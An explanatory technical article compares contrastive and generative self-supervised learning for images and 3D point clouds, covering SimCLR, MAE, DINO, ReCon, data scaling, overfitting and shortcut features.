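# Contrastive and generative self-supervised learning: data scaling, overfitting and scarce data

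## What are contrastive and generative self-supervised learning?

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data, using the data itself as the training signal. A program hides or alters part of each item, and the network has to recover something about the original. After this stage, called pretraining, a researcher adapts the network to a task with labels, such as naming the animal in a photograph. The pretrained network usually needs fewer labels than one that starts from random weights.

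Two families of methods dominate self-supervised learning on images. *Self-supervised Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes them by how they use the output of the encoder, the network that turns an item into a list of numbers called its representation. A generative method adds a second network, the decoder, which reconstructs the item from its representation. A contrastive method has no decoder and compares representations with one another. *A survey on design choices for self-supervised learning in computer vision* (Wittscher, 2026) rates the two as equally important for images, whereas generative methods dominate in language. Despite their name, generative methods in this setting reconstruct images only to train the encoder, and they discard the decoder after pretraining.

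A common claim is that contrastive methods need a lot of data and otherwise learn shortcuts, while generative methods learn from little data but stop improving as more is added. Whether this is true depends partly on what each method computes and partly on what counts as data.

### One image through a contrastive method

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes SimCLR, one of the simplest contrastive methods. Given a photograph of a dog in a park, SimCLR cuts out a random rectangle, resizes it, distorts its colours and blurs it, then repeats the process on the original photograph with new random choices. One of the two resulting views might show the dog's head with a blue tint, and the other its hind legs on greyish grass. The encoder turns each view into 2,048 numbers, and a small extra network, the projection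 head, reduces these to 128. This gives one short vector for each view, $z_1$ and $z_2$.

Every other photograph in the batch goes through the same steps. A batch of $N$ photographs yields $2N$ views, so the first dog view has one true partner and $2(N-1)$ views of other photographs, the negatives. With 4,096 photographs there are 8,190 negatives. The network has to pick out the partner, and the loss for that choice is

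$$\ell = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_1,z_2)/\tau)}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_1,z_2)/\tau)+\sum_{k}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_1,z_k^{-})/\tau)}$$

Here $z_k^{-}$ is the vector of the $k$-th negative, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the true partner. A network that assigns equal probability to all 8,191 candidates has a loss of $\ln 8191$, about 9.0, and one that assigns the true partner a probability near 1 has a loss near zero. Training lowers the loss by moving the vectors of the two dog views closer together and away from those of the other views.

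The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Suppose the partner has similarity 0.9 and some negative has 0.4. The partner then weighs 1.6 times as much as that negative at $\tau = 1$, and 148 times as much at $\tau = 0.1$. A low temperature therefore concentrates the push on the few closest negatives. Too low a temperature can make the features worse even as the network gets better at the pretraining task of finding the right partner. At $\tau = 0.1$, Chen and colleagues' network found the right partner 87.8% of the time, and a simple classifier on its features reached 64.4% on ImageNet, the standard collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. At $\tau = 0.05$, the network found the partner 90.5% of the time, but the classifier fell to 59.7%.

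The loss is a version of InfoNCE, a name that comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, who applied it to speech, text and images; *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) still gives it in essentially this form. Van den Oord and colleagues also derived a bound,

$$I \ge \log N_c - \mathcal{L}$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between the two matched items (how much one tells about the other), $N_c$ is the number of candidates and $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss. Since the loss cannot go below zero, 8,191 candidates can never certify more than about 9.0 units of shared information, and the bound tightens as candidates are added. That gives one argument for large batches. It is less clear that mutual information explains why the features are useful, and Chen and colleagues leave that open.

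### The same image through a masked autoencoder

The main generative method for images is the masked autoencoder (MAE), from *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021). MAE divides the dog photograph, now 224 by 224 pixels, into a grid of 196 patches, each 16 pixels square. It then hides 75% of them at random, leaving 49 visible and 147 hidden.

The encoder is a Vision Transformer (ViT), a network that handles an image as a sequence of patches. It receives only the 49 visible patches, each with a code for its position, and produces 49 vectors. The decoder takes those vectors together with 147 copies of a placeholder, one for each hidden position, and outputs 768 numbers per hidden patch: 16 × 16 pixels in three colours. The loss is the mean squared error

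$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MAE}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}\frac{1}{768}\,\lVert x_i-\hat{x}_i\rVert^2$$

where $M$ is the set of hidden patches, $x_i$ holds the true pixels of patch $i$ and $\hat{x}_i$ the predicted ones. Visible patches do not count. The decoder is deliberately small, with under a tenth of the encoder's computation per patch.

MAE hides three quarters of each picture, far more than the 15% of words typically masked in training BERT, a language model. The reason, according to He and colleagues, is that images are repetitive. A network can fill in one missing patch by extending the lines and textures around it, without recognizing that the picture contains a dog. Their results fit this explanation, with a simple classifier on MAE features scoring 73.5% at 75% masking and as little as 54.6% at lower ratios.

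MAE computes the loss for each photograph without using any others, whereas the SimCLR loss for the dog photograph depends on the rest of the batch. MAE also depends far less on the choice of alterations. Without cropping, flipping or recolouring, its accuracy after further training on labels fell only from 84.9% to 84.0%.

### DINO, BYOL, BEiT and I-JEPA on the map

The negatives in SimCLR help prevent collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same vector. If training only pulled matching views together, collapse would satisfy the objective perfectly. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) showed that a method can avoid collapse without negatives. In this method, BYOL, an online network receives one view of an image and predicts a target network's output for the other view. The target network's weights are a slow-moving average of the online network's.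 Collapse remains a possible solution, but training did not end up there. Grill and colleagues hypothesize that the extra prediction step and the slow-moving target together make collapse unstable.

DINO, introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), works similarly. A student network learns to match the output of a teacher network across different crops of an image. The teacher's weights are an average of the student's past weights. Two adjustments to the teacher's output prevent collapse. Centring stops any one dimension from dominating, and sharpening stops the output from becoming uniform. Caron and colleagues state that DINO has no contrastive loss.

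Like MAE, BEiT and I-JEPA hide parts of the image, but they predict something other than pixels. Bao, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *BEiT*, hide about 40% of the patches, in blocks, and train the network to predict the "visual token" of each hidden patch. Each token is one of 8,192 codes from a separate network trained beforehand. I-JEPA, introduced in *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), predicts the representation of a hidden block, which a slow-moving copy of the encoder computes from the full image. I-JEPA doesn't need altered views of the image, but collapse is again a risk because the network supplies its own targets. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) treats this kind of latent prediction as a separate class.

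| Method | What the network must match or predict | Guard against collapse | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | The other view, among thousands of candidates | Negatives | Joint-embedding, contrastive |
| BYOL | Target network's output for the other view | Prediction step, slow target | Joint-embedding |
| DINO | Teacher's output for another view | Centring, sharpening, slow teacher | Joint-embedding |
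| I-JEPA | Representation of hidden blocks | Slow target encoder | Latent prediction |
| BEiT | Token codes of hidden patches | None needed: targets are fixed | Masked prediction |
| MAE | Pixels of hidden patches | None needed: targets are fixed | Masked prediction |

Some methods straddle the rows. DINOv2 and DINOv3, for instance, combine a DINO-style loss with latent prediction of hidden patches.

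Many papers call the whole joint-embedding family "contrastive". Liu and colleagues list BYOL under contrastive learning in the same table that marks it as having no negative samples, and *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues, 2026) also classes DINO as contrastive. This is partly because contrastive learning can be defined as any training that measures similarity between representations, which makes negatives optional. It is also partly because BYOL took its altered views and projection head from SimCLR and changed little besides the loss and the second network. The broad use of the term is harmless in a survey, but it causes trouble when the question is how much data a method needs. A DINO result on a small dataset is weak evidence about InfoNCE, because DINO doesn't use negatives and so can't be harmed by having too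 few.

### What "more data" can mean

"Amount of data" can refer to at least four quantities. Unique images are the different photographs in the dataset. Samples seen are the photographs processed during training, counting repeats. An epoch is one pass through the dataset, so the number of samples seen equals the number of unique images times the number of epochs. Labels are separate because pretraining uses none.

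El-Nouby, Izacard and colleagues (2021), in *Are Large-scale Datasets Necessary for Self-Supervised Pre-training?*, kept the first two apart by lengthening training as they shrank ImageNet:

| Share of ImageNet | Unique images | Epochs | Samples seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,280,000 | 300 | 384,000,000 |
| 10% | 128,000 | 3,000 | 384,000,000 |
| 1% | 12,800 | 30,000 | 384,000,000 |

At a batch size of 1,024, each row represents 375,000 updates of the network. Training on the 10% subset for 300 epochs as well would have given it a tenth of the updates, and a poor score might have meant only that training stopped too early. Each pass draws a new crop or mask, so the repeats are not exact copies, but they still come from the same images.

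Epochs are a poor unit for comparing contrastive and generative methods. Kaiming He and colleagues point out that the encoder of MAE, a generative method, processes 25% of an image's patches per epoch, while a contrastive method with two views processes 200%. By that count, 1,600 epochs of MAE equal 400 full passes over the dataset, and 300 epochs of MoCo v3, a contrastive method, equal 600. The MAE run also took less time on the same hardware, 31 hours against 36.

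People also confuse having few labels with having few images. Chen and colleagues reported good results with 1% of the ImageNet labels, about 13 per class, but they had pretrained on all the images. Their result therefore doesn't show how well the method would work with few images.

### How researchers score a pretrained network

A linear probe freezes the encoder and trains one linear classifier on its output, so it measures how well a weighted sum of the features predicts the class. The k-nearest-neighbour test works without any training. It stores the features of the labelled images, finds those closest to a new image's features (20 neighbours worked best for Caron and colleagues) and predicts the new image's class by a vote among their labels. Caron and colleagues added this test because scores on the other tests varied widely with settings such as the learning rate. Fine-tuning continues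 training the whole network on labelled data.

The tests can rank the same two networks in opposite order. MAE with a large ViT scores 73.5% on ImageNet by linear probe, 81.0% when He and colleagues also tune the last of its 24 blocks, and 84.9% with full fine-tuning. MoCo v3 scores higher than MAE on the linear probe but lower once even one block is tuned. Fine-tuning on all of ImageNet is also a limited test of pretraining, because much of the accuracy comes from the 1.28 million labels. The same network without any pretraining reaches 82.5%, which leaves little room for pretraining methods to differ.

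Masked models can look very weak without fine-tuning. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* reports that on iNaturalist 2018, a collection of species photographs, a linear probe reached 32.9% accuracy with a huge MAE model and 55.9% with a smaller DINO model. This seems to have several compatible causes.

Some of the information in a masked model's features can't be read by a linear classifier. The same is true of contrastive features. When van den Oord and colleagues used theirs to classify speech sounds, a linear classifier scored 64.6% and one with a hidden layer scored 72.5%. Masked models also score lower on linear probes because their last layers specialise in reconstruction. He and colleagues moved more of that work to the decoder by deepening it from one block to eight, which raised linear-probe accuracy from 65.5% to 73.5% and left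 fine-tuning accuracy almost unchanged (84.8% and 84.9%).

The usual way of reading out a ViT also puts masked models at a disadvantage. Tests often use a single summary token to represent the whole image. Joint-embedding methods commonly train that token directly, but in MAE the loss doesn't apply to it. *Beyond [cls]* (Przewięźlikowski, Balestriero and colleagues, 2024) found that MAE's summary token spreads its attention almost evenly over the patches, so the background counts about as much as the main object. Fine-tuning made the attention selective. A light add-on that weights the patches by relevance did too, and it improved masked models' scores without retraining them.

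Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues found that the strongest directions of variation in masked models' patch features encode position (left or right, top or bottom) more than content. This pattern was absent in DINO but present in I-JEPA, which does not predict pixels, so pixel targets cannot be the whole explanation. Removing those directions improved results without fine-tuning, as expected if position had dominated the distances used in a nearest-neighbour test.

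### Three things that go by the name of overfitting

In the textbook sense, a network overfits when its loss keeps falling on the training images but stalls or rises on held-out images. For MAE, this would mean reconstructing training images from memory. The gap between the two losses measures overfitting only on the pretraining task, so a network might memorise much of its training data and still learn features that are useful for other tasks.

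Overfitting can also refer to performance on those other tasks. El-Nouby and colleagues pretrained models on 10% of ImageNet for increasing numbers of epochs and measured how well they transferred to recognising species. Accuracy rose, levelled off at around 3,000 epochs and then dipped slightly. They call the dip overfitting, and saw more of it when pretraining on Stanford Cars, a much smaller dataset.

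People also say that a contrastive model has overfitted when it has learned a shortcut, a simple feature that solves the pretraining task but is of little use afterwards. (Feature suppression, where a network learns some of the features that would solve its task and ignores the others, is a closely related failure.) In an example from Chen and colleagues, two crops of one photograph tend to share a colour distribution, and a colour histogram is enough to tell photographs apart, so a network can match crops by colour and never learn what a dog looks like. The shortcut works just as well on new photographs, so the training and validation losses can be equal even when the network relies on it. A later task or a change to the views exposes the problem. When Chen and colleagues raised the strength of the colour distortion from one-eighth to full, SimCLR's linear-probe accuracy rose from 59.6%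 to 63.2%, while a supervised network's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 75.7%. This suggests that the distortion helped SimCLR by spoiling the shortcut and not just by adding variety.

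## Where does the claim of two opposite data problems come from?

Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) state the claim most directly in *Contrast with Reconstruct*, a paper on 3D shapes. They pretrained networks on between 1% and 100% of one dataset and wrote that contrastive models suffer from "representation over-fitting" when data is scarce, while generative models suffer from "data filling", meaning that they gain little from additional data. Their method, ReCon, combines the two families to avoid both problems.

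### The experiment on ShapeNet

Qi and colleagues worked with point clouds, which describe an object as a list of 3D coordinates on its surface. They pretrained on ShapeNet, which has about 51,000 computer-made models of objects such as chairs and aeroplanes, in 55 categories. The usual training split contains 41,952 of them, so 1% is about 420 shapes. The full split is a third the size of the 10% ImageNet subset that El-Nouby and colleagues used. Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Learning 3D Representations from Procedural 3D Programs*, attribute the shortage of 3D data to the skill and equipment needed to design or scan each object. After pretraining, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned each network on ScanObjectNN, a set of about 15,000 scans of real objects in 15 categories, and measured accuracy on its hardest variant.

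The masked-prediction method in the comparison was Point-MAE, which applies the idea of MAE to point clouds. Its patches are groups of neighbouring points, and it predicts the coordinates of the hidden points. Points have no fixed order, so the loss can't compare them one by one as it would compare pixels. Point-MAE instead uses the Chamfer distance between the predicted points $P$ and the true points $G$:

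$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{a \in P}\min_{b \in G}\lVert a-b\rVert^2+\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{b \in G}\min_{a \in P}\lVert a-b\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when predicted points are far from every true point, and the second is large when true points have no predicted point nearby.

Masked prediction improved accuracy considerably with about 25% of ShapeNet (10,500 shapes), and the remaining data added little. Contrastive pretraining did not help with less than about 90% of the data. The scores below are for the full dataset. The ReCon network has 43.6 million parameters, about twice as many as the standard Transformer.

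| Pretraining objective | Network | ScanObjectNN accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Standard Transformer | 79.11% |
| Masked prediction (Point-MAE) | Standard Transformer | 85.18% |
| Both losses, one shared network | Standard Transformer | 82.53% |
| Both losses, separate networks | Two standard Transformers | 85.05% |
| None | ReCon network | 81.64% |
| Contrastive, with category labels | ReCon network | 81.70% |
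| Contrastive, with images and text | ReCon network | 82.48% |
| Masked prediction (Point-MAE) | ReCon network | 88.42% |
| ReCon | ReCon network | 90.63% |

On the ReCon network, contrastive pretraining added 0.06 or 0.84 points, and masked prediction added 6.78 points. By these figures, the 90% threshold separates no benefit from a very small one.

Training time may also have affected the curves. If the published schedule of 300 epochs was used for every subset, the models trained on smaller subsets also got fewer updates. El-Nouby and colleagues avoided this problem by adding epochs.

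### What the two labels cover

The term "representation over-fitting" covers both a measured result, that contrastive pretraining failed to improve accuracy on ScanObjectNN, and an explanation, that contrastive models find shortcuts that fit the limited data and learn only trivial features. As support, Qi and colleagues report that the contrastive loss on ShapeNet's test split settled at 0.052 for the plain contrastive model and 0.034 for ReCon. The plain model's higher loss on new shapes could mean that it overfit in the usual sense, or that it learned the task less well. The higher loss is weak evidence of a shortcut, because a shortcut need not raise it.

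Poor tuning could explain part of the failure. The contrastive model with images and text scored 82.48% at a learning rate of 0.0005, but 86.49% at 0.0001, almost five points better than no pretraining. At 0.001 it scored only 67.45%. Qi and colleagues suspect that scarce data causes this sensitivity. Still, every run used the full dataset of about 42,000 shapes, so contrastive pretraining can help with that much data. The 90% threshold may well change with the learning rate.

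The contrastive methods also differ from SimCLR. One version uses ShapeNet's category labels and treats all the chairs in a batch as partners, so it isn't self-supervised in the usual sense. The other uses pretrained image and text networks to match a point cloud with a rendered image of the object and a text naming its category. The negatives are the images and texts of all other objects in the batch. Because a batch has 128 objects and ShapeNet has only 55 categories, many of the negative texts name the object's own category, and the loss pushes chairs away from the word "chair". Qi and colleagues suspect that ShapeNet's limited variety makes the negatives noisy. Adding more shapes from the same 55 categories would not fix this.

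The ReCon paper uses "data filling" to mean saturation. Its evidence is that masked prediction gained little when the pretraining set grew from roughly 10,500 to 42,000 shapes. The test still had room for improvement, since ReCon scored higher after pretraining on the same shapes. The paper also claims that contrastive models would gain more from larger datasets, but its experiment didn't show this, and masked prediction was still well ahead at the largest size. The paper supports this claim by citing work on images, including a study of data scaling in masked image models by Xie and colleagues (2022) and a paper on fine-tuning CLIP. CLIP is a contrastive model, but it learned from images with captions, so its success doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

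### Why adding the two losses did worse

In the simplest combination, a single Transformer learned masked prediction from its patch vectors and contrastive matching from a global vector. It scored 82.53%, less than masked prediction alone. Qi and colleagues looked for the reason in attention distance, the average distance between a patch and the other patches it draws information from. The contrastive model drew on patches across the whole object, while the masked model drew mostly on nearby ones. They conjecture that the two losses conflict because each pushes the shared network towards a different pattern.

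They also trained two separate Transformers, one for each loss, and joined their outputs for fine-tuning. This reached 85.05%, close to the 85.18% that Point-MAE scores on a standard Transformer. Point-MAE's higher score of 88.42% comes from using the ReCon network. By this comparison, sharing a network lowered the score by about 2.7 points, and separating the losses recovered nearly all of that but did not improve on Point-MAE alone. The comparison is rough because the fine-tuning settings may have differed. It supports the idea of a conflict inside the shared network, but not specifically the idea that attention distance causes it.

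### How ReCon combines them

ReCon keeps the two losses separate but lets the contrastive part use what the masked part has learned. Its encoder learns masked prediction, as in Point-MAE. A decoder runs alongside the encoder and holds a few learned vectors called global queries. At each of the 12 layers, cross-attention updates these queries with information from the encoder's patch features. The contrastive loss applies only to the queries.

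The encoder passes information to the decoder, but a stop-gradient ensures that training on the contrastive task updates only the decoder's weights, not the encoder's. Without the stop-gradient, accuracy fell from 90.63% to 81.60%, about the same as with no pretraining. Qi and colleagues remove it during fine-tuning because both parts then serve the same task.

The best version of ReCon trains its queries to match the outputs of frozen image and text networks, without using negatives. Because these networks are frozen, collapse is not a risk. Among image methods, it is therefore closer to a joint-embedding method with fixed targets than to SimCLR. Using InfoNCE instead scored 90.11%, half a percentage point lower.

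ReCon improves on Point-MAE by 2.21 points when both use the same network. The gain is 1.31 points with the category-label loss, which needs no images or text, and 1.90 points with images and text but no pretrained teacher networks. The paper's headline figure of 91.26% also includes a voting procedure at test time, and comparing it with Point-MAE's original 85.18% makes the gain look much larger. Network size doesn't explain all of that difference, because a small ReCon with about half of Point-MAE's parameters scored 89.10%.

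These differences come mainly from one test, and fine-tuning choices can change its scores by more than ReCon's gain. ReCon scored 90.63% when the objects were rotated during fine-tuning and 87.02% when they were rescaled and shifted. On ModelNet40, a cleaner test made of synthetic objects, the network without pretraining reaches 91.6% and ReCon 94.1%, which leaves little room to separate the methods.

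### Does later 3D work support the claim?

Later studies support parts of the claim, but most of them changed the network, the objective or the length of training along with the data. The closest comparison is in *Asymmetric Dual Self-Distillation for 3D Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Leijenaar and Kasaei, 2025). They pretrained on the same ShapeNet data and tested on the same variant of ScanObjectNN, using a 22-million-parameter Transformer that scores 83.5% without pretraining. A version that matched views, as DINO does, scored 88.72%, and one that predicted the latent representations of masked patches scored 88.58%.

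View matching therefore worked as well as masked prediction on about 42,000 shapes, but it depended heavily on the views. Accuracy fell to 85.64% without the smallest crops and to 82.13% without any cropping, which was worse than no pretraining. The number of shapes was the same in each case, so the choice of views alone determined whether pretraining helped. As with DINO, this result is weak evidence about InfoNCE, but a joint-embedding method can evidently work on a small dataset.

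Leijenaar and Kasaei also trained a single encoder on both objectives, without ReCon's barrier between them, and reached 90.53%. This nearly matches ReCon's result, but their model used half as many parameters and no images or text. The attention distances of their latent-prediction model resembled those of the view-matching model, unlike those of masked autoencoders. Leijenaar and Kasaei suggest that this similarity is why the objectives combine well, which fits Qi and colleagues' conjecture about conflicting patterns.

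With 930,752 shapes, the combined method rose to 92.89% at the same network size, and its linear-probe accuracy rose from 83.33% to 91.31%. This is the best evidence here that 3D pretraining benefits from more data, but the larger dataset includes 16,034 scans from ScanObjectNN itself, and the number of samples seen also grew, from about 13 million to 93 million. The result also doesn't establish which of the two objectives gained more.

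The evidence on whether masked prediction saturates is mixed. Chen and Cheng pretrained Point-MAE on 150,000 shapes that a program had assembled from cubes, spheres, cylinders, cones and rings. Although these shapes don't represent real objects, the network scored 85.5% on ScanObjectNN, compared with 85.2% after pretraining on ShapeNet and 77.2% with no pretraining. Point-MAE seems to learn general geometry and to gain little from ShapeNet's recognisable objects, such as chairs and aeroplanes, which may be why a quarter of ShapeNet was nearly enough for it. The similar scores from 42,000 ShapeNet shapes and 150,000 generated ones look like saturation, but the kind of shape also changed, and Chen and Cheng found that larger and more varied sets of generated shapes did improve results. PointGPT, another generative method, improved from 86.9% to 91.1% when its developers scaled up pretraining,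 though the network also became 14 times as large.

ReCon's successor, ReCon++, leaves the same ambiguity. Based on an ablation, *ShapeLLM* (2024) attributes ReCon++'s improvement to scaling up and to learning from several rendered views of each object. This result concerns the combined method, not contrastive or generative learning alone.

Work on whole scenes points to a problem that affects both families. Wu, DeTone and colleagues (2025), in *Sonata*, found that earlier methods had learned a "geometric shortcut", with features that mostly tracked a point's height or the direction of the surface. A network for point clouds needs the coordinates to know which points are neighbours, so masking can't fully hide them. PointContrast, a contrastive method, scored 5.6 on a linear probe that labels the points of indoor scans, and Masked Scene Contrast, which adds reconstruction to contrastive learning,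 scored 21.8. (The score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions, out of 100.)

Wu and colleagues replaced both losses with self-distillation, the student-and-teacher training that DINO uses. In experiments that started from about 23,000 scenes, removing the part of the network that restored fine spatial detail raised the score from 20.7 to 60.4. The final model, with 140,000 scenes and a larger network, reached 72.5, so much of the improvement came from blocking the shortcut. They abandoned contrastive learning partly because the number of point pairs it has to compare limits scaling, which conflicts with the idea that contrastive methods are the ones that scale well.

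More data can even do harm if it is too varied. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Utonia*, pooled indoor scans, outdoor laser scans and single objects, and trained one network by self-distillation on all of them. A network's basic unit of distance might then span centimetres in one dataset and metres in another. The pooled network did worse than separate ones on all three tests until they rescaled the data to a common unit, again measuring average overlap:

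| Test | Separate training | Pooled, original scales | Pooled, common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scans (ScanNet200) | 34.4 | 29.1 | 33.5 |
| Outdoor scans (Waymo) | 60.5 | 43.9 | 56.6 |
| Object parts (PartNetE) | 41.6 | 39.5 | 43.5 |

After further changes, Zhang and colleagues trained a final model on 250,000 point clouds and a million computer-made objects. A linear probe on it scored 80.4% on the hardest variant of ScanObjectNN, about three points less than Leijenaar and Kasaei's combined method had reached with ShapeNet alone. The networks and probes differ, but a small dataset of single objects may also suit this test better than a much larger mixture.

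## Why can a contrastive model solve its task without learning useful features?

A contrastive loss measures only how well a network picks out the matching view, so any feature that identifies the match will lower the loss, including shortcuts that aren't useful for other tasks. Qi and colleagues attributed their weak contrastive results on ShapeNet to such shortcuts but did not show which one their network had found. Studies on images have tested the idea more directly by removing or adding shortcuts.

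### How little information the task needs

Suppose a network has to find the partner of a view among 4,096 candidates. A code of $b$ bits can distinguish at most $2^b$ items, so the network needs at least $\log_2 4096 = 12$ bits that are the same in both views. Twelve bits are enough only if every candidate has a different code. If the 12-bit codes are random, about one other candidate will share the partner's code on average, and a network that guesses among the matches will be right 63% of the time. Fifteen random bits raise this to 94%, and 20 bits to 99.8%.

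A photograph contains far more than 12 bits of information unrelated to its subject. If a network can distinguish 16 levels each of average red, green and blue, it can assign an image one of 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 codes, which is 12 bits. Real photographs are spread unevenly across these codes, so the averages carry somewhat less than 12 bits, but a full colour histogram carries much more.

Once such a feature works, training does little to make the network learn another. The pull between two matching vectors and the total push away from the negatives are both proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the true partner. At $p = 0.99$, both are a hundredth of their maximum. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) demonstrates this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. SimCLR's loss quickly dropped to zero when each image had a different watermark in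 its corner, but fell much more slowly without watermarks.

Shortcuts can also come from the training code. SimCLR's encoder rescales its activations using averages over a group of images, and both views of a photograph are processed on the same processor. If each processor computes its own averages, those averages leak information about which views belong together. Chen and colleagues prevented this by computing the averages across all processors.

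In real data, a shortcut may be a real property of the image that is wrong for the intended task. *CytoNet* (2025) describes a SimCLR model trained on microscope images of the human cerebral cortex. For four randomly chosen patches, the most similar patches mostly shared tissue shape and blood vessels, and often came from a different brain area. This is only an illustration, but blood vessels are a plausible shortcut because they differ from place to place and remain visible after recolouring.

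### How colour distortion removes a shortcut

SimCLR recolours each view independently, so two crops of one photograph no longer have matching colour histograms. The network then has to match them using other features, such as shape or texture. *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier ImageNet experiments in which SimCLR lost 27.6 points of accuracy and BYOL lost 13.1 when the views differed only in cropping and resizing.

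Colour distortion alone is not enough either. *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) quotes SimCLR's linear-probe accuracy as 56.3% with cropping and colour distortion, and 18.8% with colour distortion alone. Without different crops, the outlines in the two views line up exactly, which presumably gives the network another easy way to match them. In SimCLR's experiments, no single alteration produced good features, even though the network could match views of the same image almost perfectly.

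The alterations also have to remove the particular shortcut the model would otherwise use. In the SimCLR paper, a supervised network reached its best accuracy, 77.1%, with AutoAugment, a set of alterations tuned for supervised learning. SimCLR reached 61.1% with AutoAugment, compared with 64.5% with crops, strong colour distortion and blur.

Removing a shortcut discards information that some later task may need. Chen and colleagues added random rotations to SimCLR's alterations, then trained a classifier to tell which of four rotations an image had undergone. The classifier was right 67.6% of the time using the encoder's output, but only 25.6% using the output of the projection head, where the loss applies, compared with 25% for guessing. The encoder keeps more of this information, which is one reason to discard the projection head after pretraining.

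Moutakanni and colleagues found that the usual alterations can hurt DINOv2's performance. On a traffic-sign test, it scored 80.3% after pretraining with them and 85.1% after pretraining with only fixed-scale crops and masking. On a logo test, however, it did better with the usual alterations, scoring 80.1% rather than 76.9%.

### A minimal loss does not determine the features

One might hope that training to a low enough loss would eventually force the network to learn everything useful. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved that it need not. As the number of negatives grows, the InfoNCE loss, minus a constant, approaches

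$$\frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-f(x^+)\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}_{x^+}\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\,e^{f(x^+)^\top f(x^-)/\tau}$$

where $f$ is the encoder, whose output vectors have length 1, $x$ and $x^+$ are two views of one item, and $x^-$ is a view of another. The first term is zero when both views get the same vector. The second is smallest when the vectors of different items spread evenly over the sphere.

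Suppose each image's colour and shape are independent, and each varies enough to cover the sphere evenly by itself. An encoder that outputs only the colour then minimises the loss, and so does one that outputs only the shape. Robinson and colleagues showed that for any such feature, one optimal encoder discards it and another distinguishes it. The loss in this proof is an average over the entire distribution of images, so even unlimited data would not determine which of these encoders is learned. The proof assumes very rich features and an encoder that can compute any function. It shows that an encoder can minimise the loss while suppressing a feature, but not that a real network will do so.

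A network's tendency to find simple solutions may determine which features it learns. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) analysed a linear model with a related contrastive loss. The optimal solution with the smallest weights suppressed useful features when the representation had too few dimensions, or when the alterations preserved irrelevant features better than relevant ones. The analysis assumes a balanced dataset with enough examples to keep noise small, so scarce data doesn't cause the suppression in this model.

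Robinson and colleagues then looked for the effect by training 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings on Trifeature, a set of artificial images in which colour, shape and texture each take ten values. Encoders with a lower InfoNCE loss made fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. Similarly, among seven encoders trained on photographs with handwritten digits pasted on top, those with a lower loss were better at recognising the digits and worse at recognising the objects. These are correlations across settings, but they are a reason not to choose a model by its contrastive loss.

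Some methods suppress features more than others. In *Learning the Unlearned*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) measured SimCLR's accuracy on Trifeature as 100% for colour, 92% for texture and 44% for shape. MoCo-v2, a contrastive method that keeps a queue of negatives from earlier batches, reached 85% for shape.

### What happens when researchers plant a shortcut

Chen, Luo and Li (2020) controlled the size of the shortcut in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*. They gave each image a random whole number, wrote it in binary and added each digit as a channel alongside red, green and blue. SimCLR's alterations changed only the colour channels, so both views of an image had the same number.

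On CIFAR-10, fewer than 15 added bits were enough to make the network ignore the colour channels completely. This fits the earlier calculation that 15 random bits would identify the partner about 97% of the time in a batch of 1,024 photographs. Other contrastive losses, different batch sizes and a MoCo-style memory of negatives did not prevent this. A lower temperature helped slightly but reduced accuracy when no bits were added. BYOL was also affected in preliminary tests, so the problem isn't confined to methods with negatives.

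Random channels are an extreme case, because no alteration touches them. In a more natural test, Chen, Luo and Li placed two handwritten digits on one canvas and enlarged one of them. The table gives linear-probe accuracy at a temperature of 0.2:

| Width of the second digit | SimCLR, 20-pixel digit | SimCLR, second digit | Supervised, 20-pixel digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
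| 50 pixels | 87.5% | 99.0% | 99.2% |
| 60 pixels | 24.9% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| 80 pixels | 20.3% | 99.4% | 99.0% |

An untrained network scores about 16.5% on the small digit, so by the last row SimCLR had learned almost nothing about it. The supervised network learned both digits because its labels required both. At a temperature of 0.05, SimCLR still reached 39.9% on the small digit when it appeared beside the largest digit. Only size determined which digit the network learned, although either was equally valid for matching views.

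### Does a small dataset make shortcuts more likely?

The number of images has little effect on how much information the task needs. Telling apart all 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 takes about 15.6 bits, and telling apart all 1.28 million in ImageNet takes about 20.3. In practice the network only has to separate the images in a batch, and a batch of 4,096 needs 12 bits whichever dataset it comes from. Chen, Luo and Li found that their random bits were as harmful on ImageNet as on smaller datasets. If small datasets do worse, the cause must be something else that tends to come with having few images.

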